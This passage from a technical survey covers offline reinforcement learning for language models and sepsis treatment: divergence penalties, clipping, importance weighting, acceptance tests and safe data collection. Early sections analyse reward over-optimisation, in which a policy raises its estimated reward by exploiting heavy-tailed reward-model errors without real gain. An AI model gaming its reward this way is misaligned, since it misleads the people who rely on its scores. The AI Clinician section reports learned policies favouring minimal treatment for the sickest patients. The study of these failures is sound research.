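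The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The reference model then produces an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time raises the average estimated reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference model. A policy that produces answers with errors above a million 0.001% of the time gets the same increase with a KL divergence of 0.0003. Nearly all answers are unchanged, so the true value barely changes.

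Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed error, some policy has an arbitrarily high estimated reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true value. This cannot happen when the error is light-tailed. For example, if the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 can raise its average by only about 0.02.

The chi-squared divergence works much better in this example, rising from about 100,000 for the first policy to about 100 million for the second while the KL divergence falls. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound given earlier, a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 limits the rise in the average error to half the error's standard deviation, or 0.43 with the 1/t³ tail. The bound sets no limit when errors are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite.

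The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues point out that training may not find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts generated by a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. A search for texts with extreme rewards found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed heavier tails.

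### The case for KL

Kwa and colleagues themselves provide part of the defence. They prove that loosening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice, because earlier experiments found over-optimisation even though reward models appear light-tailed.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, combine a KL penalty with pessimistic reward estimates by applying the exponential rule to the lowered estimates. The log only has to cover the best policy, and the number of records needed for a shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in earlier results that assumed only this coverage. For a shortfall of 0.01, that is 100 records instead of 10,000, ignoring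 constant factors.

But the two sides measure shortfall differently. Zhao and colleagues include the KL penalty in the objective, so they compare against the best policy under that penalised objective. Huang and colleagues measure true reward alone, for which the 1/ε² growth is unavoidable. A user who wants to stay near the reference model for its own sake, perhaps to preserve its fluency, has reason to prefer the first measure. Even on that measure, Zhao and colleagues prove that KL needs good coverage of the best policy to reach the 1/ε rate, while penalties with stronger curvature, including chi-squared, reach it without a coverage condition or pessimism.

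*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the best policy as necessary and sufficient for learning with a KL penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate for the other direction, KL(β‖π), again using pessimism. It also notes that a learner using KL(π‖β) without pessimism can reach this rate only if the log covers every policy or the number of records may grow exponentially with 1/λ.

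The practical argument for KL is that the choice of divergence matters little when the policy changes only slightly, because KL is then about half the chi-squared divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) says KL is strictly worse than chi-squared in the worst case, but should work well if the trained policy stays near the reference model. This agrees with the first row of the summarisation results, where χPO had almost no advantage after a single epoch.

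### When another model wrote the answers

Both penalties measure distance from the reference model, which indicates coverage only if that model wrote the logged answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that it often didn't. UltraFeedback, a widely used log of comparisons, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't obtain. An answer can then look well covered because the reference model often gives it, even though no logged comparison contains it.

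The PEPO method uses disagreement between models instead of the distance. It splits the log into separate parts, trains one model on each, and weights every answer by the lowest probability any model gives it. Suppose three models give a familiar answer probabilities of 30%, 35% and 28%, and an unfamiliar one 40%, 2% and 1%. Ignoring a scaling factor for each model, the familiar answer gets a weight of 28% and the unfamiliar one 1%, whereas averaging would give 31% and 14%.

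To sample from the result, the program draws an answer from one model. It keeps the answer with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the models gives it, divided by the probability from the model that produced it. The more the models' probabilities differ, the more draws the program needs. Barla and colleagues report consistent gains over DPO for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Their proof covers only finite sets of prompts and answers, and each model learns from only a fraction of the comparisons.

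### Clipping and rare words

Much current training for mathematics and programming uses answers generated during training instead of a fixed log. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model generates a group of answers to each question, and a program scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and GRPO applies the clipped PPO objective described earlier to each token.

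With the usual ε of 0.2, the training objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability at 1.2% if the token started at 1%. For a token that started at 90%, the limit is 108%, so its probability can rise to 99.9% without reaching the limit. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the model's answers to some questions became nearly identical during training and attributes this to the asymmetry. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%, which fits the explanation.

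*DAPO* raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.28% in one batch instead of 1.2%. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. The higher upper limit makes little difference in one batch, but the effect compounds. A good token that reached the limit in every batch would rise from 1% to 50% in 16 batches instead of 22.

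The higher limit kept the model's output more varied. When the developers added it, accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 36% to 38%, or about half a problem. All the changes together raised accuracy from 30% to 50%, and the largest single gain, 8 points, came from discarding questions that the model always or never answered correctly. The developers added the changes one after another and averaged 32 attempts per problem, but they don't report repeated training runs, so the two-point gain could be due to chance.

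Most later work agrees on the problem but disagrees with the fix. *BandPO* objects that a limit high enough to help rare tokens doesn't restrict common ones. In its example, the limit would let a token with 80% probability gain 400 percentage points, when it can gain at most 20. *BandPO* therefore makes the limit depend on the token's probability. *SSPO* (2025) describes an earlier method, DCPO, that does the same. *SSPO* itself sets the limits by entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

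*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues that the problem is using probability ratios at all. A token's probability can fall from 99% to 79.2% within the usual ratio limits, which shifts almost 20 percentage points to other tokens. The paper's method, DPPO, instead limits the divergence between the old and new policies. Computing this divergence exactly for a large vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO uses a binary approximation.

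Like *DAPO*, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping at the upper limit reduces variety, but it adds that clipping at the lower limit increases it. A developer could then adjust variety with either limit. However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cites evidence that PPO's success comes more from useful gradients and other stabilising techniques than from clipping. If so, fine adjustments to the limits may matter less than this debate suggests.

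### Text from older versions of the model

Even newly generated answers often come from a slightly older version of the model. The *DAPO* system generates 8,192 answers at a time and uses them for 16 updates, so the model has changed 15 times by the last update. Asynchronous systems keep generating text during training to avoid waiting for the longest answers, so a batch can mix answers from several versions of the model. *DORA* (2026) limits how many versions old an answer can be. In AReaL, a system described in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), different versions can write different parts of the same answer.

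Such a batch is a small log with several behaviour policies, but the developer can record the probability of every token as the model generates it. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) recommends storing that probability because the generation and training software may compute slightly different values for the same token. It also distinguishes an answer's age, counted in updates, from how much the model's probabilities have changed since the answer was generated. Old text is misleading because of this change in probabilities.

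The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by its current probability divided by its stored probability. The weight of a whole answer is the product of these ratios, so it can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000. GSPO avoids this by clipping a length-normalised ratio, which is 1.01 in this example. Other methods described in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* work on single tokens. CISPO caps each token's weight, and M2PO drops the most extreme tokens until the batch's weights are no longer too spread out.

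Capping the weights reduces variance but adds bias, mostly for rare words. If an older version of the model used a token 1% of the time and the current model uses it 10% of the time, the correct weight is 10. Capping it at 2 reduces the variance of the weights from 0.82 to 0.01, but training then treats the token as if the current model used it 2% of the time. A token with a capped weight still contributes to the gradient, whereas PPO's clipping stops its gradient altogether. ACER, an older algorithm, adds a separate term to correct the bias.

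*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the weight combines the mismatch between the two pieces of software with the age of the text. A weight of 1.5 might be a factor of 1.25 from one multiplied by 1.2 from the other. The paper also describes a study that traced the collapse of asynchronous GRPO to a bias from old text, which grew through feedback each time the system updated the model that generates answers. Old text can therefore do serious harm even when new data keep arriving.

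### What new samples can correct

Training on a fixed log cannot produce another comparison involving answer C. The *DAPO* system generates new answers as it trains, so a word that begins 1% of all answers appears at the start of about 82 answers in every batch. If an update has mistakenly made that word more likely, the scores of those answers soon reveal the error. A tight limit on increasing the probability of rare words therefore mainly delays the good ones.

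New samples correct an error only if it shows up in their scores. *DAPO* checks each final answer against a known solution, so a word that leads to wrong answers loses reward. But a fixed reward model that overrates a certain kind of answer will overrate every new example of it too, so further sampling helps the language model find and exploit the error. Huang and colleagues note that online methods reduce over-optimisation by collecting new human or AI judgements to improve the reward model, but that collecting them is costly and often impractical.

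## Testing a new policy before use and collecting a better log

A hospital has to evaluate a new treatment policy before any patient receives it, usually using only the log, whereas developers of a language model can check an update by sampling new answers.

### Reweighting the logged returns

**Importance sampling** estimates the value of a new policy by applying the inverse propensity scoring described earlier to whole episodes. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give patient i's history the weight

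wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ)

and average wᵢ × (return of patient i) over all patients. The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities under β are correct, the state contains everything relevant, and β sometimes takes every action that π might take.

Even if each probability ratio is capped at 1.5, the weight can reach 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, after 20 decisions. Such extreme weights are rare, but ordinary ones also vary a lot. Reroute(0.5, 1.5) multiplies half of β's probability by 1.5 and the other half by 0.5, so the squared ratio averages 1.25 per decision. Over 20 independent decisions, the squared weight averages 1.25²⁰, or about 87.

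The **effective sample size** expresses this spread as a number of equally weighted records:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of episodes divided by the average squared weight. For the reroute policy above, 1,000 episodes give an effective sample size of about 12. When each episode has a single decision, the average squared weight is 1 + χ²(π‖β), so a policy that moves a lot of probability to rare actions is hard to test for the same reason it is risky to learn.

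For example, a new policy might give vasopressors alone to 80% of patients in the sepsis state and fluids to the other 20%. The log has 100 patients, of whom five received vasopressors alone and 60 received fluids. Each of the five gets a weight of 0.8/0.05 = 16, each fluids patient gets a weight of one third, and everyone else gets zero. The effective sample size is 7.8. If all five vasopressor patients survived, as in the lucky log used earlier, the estimated survival rate is 95%. The policy's true survival rate is 71%, below the doctors' 74%.

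Several variants of importance sampling reduce the variance. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which adds some bias. But if only one patient's treatment agreed with the new policy throughout, the estimate is that patient's outcome, so estimated survival is either 0% or 100%. Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that point. This helps when rewards arrive along the way, but the sepsis log has one reward at the end, which must be multiplied by all the ratios. Doubly robust methods start from a model's prediction and use the weights to correct it. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that their accuracy still depends on the effective sample size.

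A restrained policy can also be untestable. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a Conservative Q-Learning policy for prescribing drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. The largest weight was about 10¹⁵, and the effective sample size was 94 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.2%, compared with a common rule of thumb of at least 10%.

### Accepting a policy only if its lower bound passes

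Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn importance sampling into an acceptance test. The user chooses a minimum performance, usually that of the old policy, and an accepted risk δ. The algorithm then works in three steps:

1. It sets aside four-fifths of the episodes for the test and searches the remaining fifth for one candidate policy.
2. It computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value from the test episodes.
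3. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in use.

The algorithm tests only one candidate because testing two policies on the same data and returning either one that passed could raise the risk of accepting a bad policy to as much as 2δ. Any learning method can supply the candidate, including Max-Reroute and SPIBB.

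Thomas and colleagues compare three lower bounds. The first replaces any weighted return above a constant c with c, which can only lower the average because they rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1. For n test episodes, the bound is

(mean of capped returns) − 7c log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − s√(2 log(2/δ)/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the capped returns. This bound needs no assumption about the shape of their distribution. The second is an ordinary t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed. The third is a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test episodes to see how much their average varies.

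Suppose we test the policy that favours vasopressors on the 100 sepsis patients, with δ = 0.05. Even with the best choice of c, the first lower bound on survival is 5%. The t-test's lower bound is 37%. Both are far below the doctors' 74%, so either test would reject the policy despite its estimated survival rate of 95%.

In a simulation with 100,000 trials, the first bound never exceeded the true value, although the chosen δ allowed it to do so 5% of the time. The bootstrap's error rate was close to the allowed 5%. The bootstrap is therefore more useful with small logs, but it lacks the strict guarantee, and Simão and colleagues describe it as tending to be too optimistic.

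The strict guarantee requires more data. Thomas and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. With 50 episodes, the first bound never allowed a policy change. It allowed improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when the algorithm used cross-validation to limit how far the candidate moved from the old policy.

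That limit is imposed by making the candidate follow a newly optimised policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. With α = 0.5, an action that the old policy took 40% of the time must have a probability between 20% and 70% under the candidate. But an action that the old policy took 1% of the time can rise to 50.5%, so the limit is more like a bound on total variation than a cap on the probability ratio. The acceptance test therefore has to catch any mistake that results from such an increase.

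Testing a policy takes much more data when episodes are long. Suppose a reroute(0.5, 1.5) policy changes 20 decisions and truly raises survival from 74% to 79%. If the weights are unrelated to the outcomes, the t-test needs about 73,000 test patients for an even chance of accepting the policy, but the sepsis log described at the start has only 19,418. If doctors could use the policy during the test, about 180 patients would be enough.

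Simão and colleagues contrast this exponential dependence on the number of decisions with SPIBB's linear dependence. However, the acceptance test does not require states to recur and also works when the state omits relevant information, as long as the recorded action probabilities are correct.

Thomas and colleagues also repeat the procedure, using each accepted policy to collect new episodes. With about 200 episodes of Mountain Car and the less strict bounds, this scored between 0.70 and 0.86, compared with about 0.60 for a single update from a fixed log of the same size. However, the risk of accepting at least one bad policy accumulates over updates. The original publication gave this risk as at most 2δ for k updates, but Thomas (2017) corrected the limit to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. For ten updates at δ = 0.05, the corrected limit is 50%. The observed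 error rate for each accepted policy was far lower, below 0.6% in every experiment.

### Choosing the settings from the same log

Every method for restraining a policy has a setting: c_max for reroute, N∧ for SPIBB, and the penalty size for pessimistic methods. Many of the benchmark studies described earlier chose these settings by running the resulting policies in a simulator, which a hospital can't do.

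The estimated value is a bad basis for choosing the limit. Any policy that satisfies a tight limit also satisfies a looser one, so loosening the limit never lowers the highest estimate. In the eleven-action example, lowering SPIBB's threshold from 20 to 10 raises the estimated value from 0.86 to 1.02, so a user who relied on the estimate would pick 10, although the true value falls to 0.64.

Testing a policy on held-out data helps, but the test is still unreliable for rare actions. Suppose a user trains on half of the 1,000 records, and the looser threshold produces a policy that always takes one rare action, whose true value is 0.5. The other half contains five records of that action. Their average exceeds the behaviour policy's value in about 21% of cases, which would wrongly support switching to the new policy. Requiring a 95% lower bound to exceed 0.86 reduces this to 0.7%, but it would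 also block most real improvements. A rare action with a true value of 1.2 would pass less than 20% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues choose α by cross-validation, which repeats the split so that every training record is held out once. This uses the log more fully but adds no records of the rare action. Their separate test set protects the user from a bad choice of α because the algorithm uses it only once.

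Choices made before training can matter as much as the constraint. Gottesman and colleagues grouped sepsis patients' measurements into 100 states and learned a policy, then repeated the procedure with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, and on only 14% with 200 states. There was no clear reason in the log alone to prefer one of these policies.

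*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* checks its estimates by comparing two evaluation methods. One capped the importance weights at 10 and combined them with a model, and the other used fitted Q-values. Their estimates differed by 0.055, more than the study's tolerance of 0.02. The gap fell to 0.007 after the researchers adjusted the reward for differences between patients who received different treatments. Although disagreement is a useful warning, agreement is weaker evidence because both methods use the same log and can share its errors.

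### The AI Clinician

These problems combine in the best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from a log, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in 2018 as *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 admissions to five intensive-care units and pooled the decisions of all the doctors. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and used the 25 dose combinations described earlier. To avoid untested treatments, they excluded any combination of state, action and next state that occurred fewer than five times.

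Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models from different random selections of patients and kept the one whose policy had the highest 95% lower bound on held-out patients. This repeats the selection problem. If all 500 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent normal errors, the highest estimate would be 3.0 standard errors too high on average, and even its lower bound would be 1.4 standard errors above the true value. The real errors were correlated because the models shared patients, so the bias was probably smaller. They then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions from another database that they had not used in training.

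The policy had a median estimated value of 84.5 there, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Survival earns 100 and death −100 at the end of the stay, discounted by 0.99 per step. If stays lasted about 14 steps, as in the first database, the doctors' value corresponds to about 83% survival, close to the 84% who actually survived in hospital, and the policy's value corresponds to about 98%. It is hard to believe that changing two treatments would improve survival that much.

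The estimate came from weighted importance sampling. Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy so that it gave the recommended dose 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 doses. This keeps every patient in the calculation but barely changes the weights. If β gave two doses the same probability, a single decision is enough to make a patient who received the recommended dose count about 2,400 times as much as one who received the other.

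Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, had published a warning about this kind of evaluation five months earlier. They trained a similar policy with the same number of states and doses. Only 25 of 3,855 test patients received the recommended treatment at every step, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Gottesman and colleagues call 25 the effective sample size, but they count every non-zero weight equally, so the formula above would give the same number or a lower one. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

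Their learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment had a poor record in the log. Minimal treatment was so rarely used that it had almost no record, and the algorithm rated it more highly by comparison.

Komorowski and colleagues also cited as evidence that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern in their data for their learned policy, random treatment and a policy of never treating anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so for almost any policy that usually recommends small doses, mortality rises as the actual dose gets further from the recommended one.

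Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the evaluation gives almost no weight to patients whom the AI would treat very differently from the doctors, whether that treatment would help or harm them. They also argued that rare events such as a sudden collapse have almost no effect on the model, because it summarises four hours at a time and records only the current state. Their reproduction recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. But it used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, so it can't show what the original system would have done.

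In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs was misleading, since the estimate keeps only patients who needed none. They argued that their policy did not have this bias because it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. They described the system as a proof of concept, far from ready to direct treatment.

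The reply answers the charge that the policy relied on treatments nobody used, at least for two-thirds of the states, but it does not resolve the evaluation problem. Each recommended treatment can be common in its state while the full sequence of recommended treatments is almost absent from the log. If doctors chose the recommended dose 25% of the time, independently at each step, fewer than one patient in 200 million would receive it at all 14 steps. Real decisions are correlated, which makes full matches more common, but Gottesman and colleagues' count shows that they can still be very rare.

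Komorowski and colleagues also used their model to simulate the doctors' policy, and it predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. This is a good check of the common transitions, but errors in rare ones would hardly change the predicted mortality because those transitions seldom occur under the doctors' policy.

Researchers are still studying how long each step should be, for example in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025). Shorter steps capture fast changes in blood pressure but add ratios to the product. If the average squared ratio stayed at 1.25 per decision, going from 18 four-hour steps to 72 one-hour steps would raise the average squared weight from 56 to 9.5 million.

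### What a better log would contain

Reweighting cannot supply the missing records, so the remaining option is to collect better ones. When comparing two actions, the variance of the difference between their average rewards is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of action i's rewards and nᵢ is its number of records. With n₁ + n₂ fixed, this variance is smallest when moving a record from one action to the other no longer reduces it, which happens when σ₁²/n₁² = σ₂²/n₂². Each action should therefore receive records in proportion to its standard deviation.

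In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 12 and means two points apart, a log of 100 records gives:

| Noisy action's share | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking correctly | Records needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.80 | 70% | 975 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 88% | 196 |
| 92% | 1.30 | 94% | 114 |

An even split is reasonable when the standard deviations are unknown, because it never needs more than twice as many records as the best split.

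Evaluating one policy requires a different log. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) starts from the fact that running a policy is not generally the most precise way to measure its value. Suppose a policy takes action A 90% of the time for a reward of 1 and action B 10% of the time for a reward of 9, so its value is 1.8. When the policy runs, the variance of a single reward is 5.76. If a program instead takes each action half the time and reweights the rewards, both actions give an estimate of 1.8, so the variance is zero.

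But B may be dangerous. Chen and colleagues therefore minimise the variance while limiting expected cost to 1 + ε times that of running the policy being evaluated. If only B has a cost, ε = 0 allows no improvement in this example. With ε = 1, the data-collection policy can take B 20% of the time, and the variance falls to 1.82. The policy being evaluated always satisfies the limit, so the best design is at least as precise as running that policy. Finding the best design requires estimates of the rewards and costs, which must come from an older log.

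In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) study how to learn about every action while keeping average reward to at least a fraction α of the current policy's. They show that mixing the current policy with uniformly random choices, as companies commonly do, is generally not the best way to explore within that limit.

If we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, there may be just one action that earns any reward. The limit is then guaranteed only if every action keeps at least α times its old probability. This is the lower bound of the reroute constraint with c_min = α, but without a cap on increases, because the purpose is now to sample rare actions more often.

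Their method, called water-filling, first multiplies every probability by α. It then gives the freed probability to the rarest action until that action is as likely as the next rarest, raises both together, and continues this way until the freed probability is used up. For a current policy of 10%, 30% and 60% and α = 0.8, the best uniform mixture takes the three actions 20.5%, 31.5% and 48% of the time. Water-filling takes them 26%, 26% and 48% of the time, so the least-sampled action gets 27% more records under the same safety limit. Uniform mixing is equally good if the limit is loose or the current policy has no more than two different probabilities.

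Applied to the sepsis state with α = 0.9 and survival as the reward, the two designs are:

| Treatment | Doctors | Uniform mixture | Water-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 10% | 12.6% | 11.75% |
| Fluids | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Vasopressors | 5% | 8.4% | 11.75% |
| Both | 25% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Survival | 74.0% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

Water-filling more than doubles the number of records of treatment with vasopressors alone. A program that made these random choices would also record their exact probabilities, and it would not reserve a drug for the sicker-looking patients in the same state. Because the probabilities stay fixed during collection, the averages avoid the bias of adaptive sampling.

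About eight more patients per thousand would die, mostly because fewer would receive both treatments and more would receive none. The formal limit would allow many more deaths, since it requires only 90% of the doctors' survival rate, which is 66.6%. Zhu and Kveton's method can also use confidence intervals from earlier data, which let it take some actions less often than α times their old probability without violating the limit. A hospital would need such evidence, and a much stricter α, before it randomised treatment this way.
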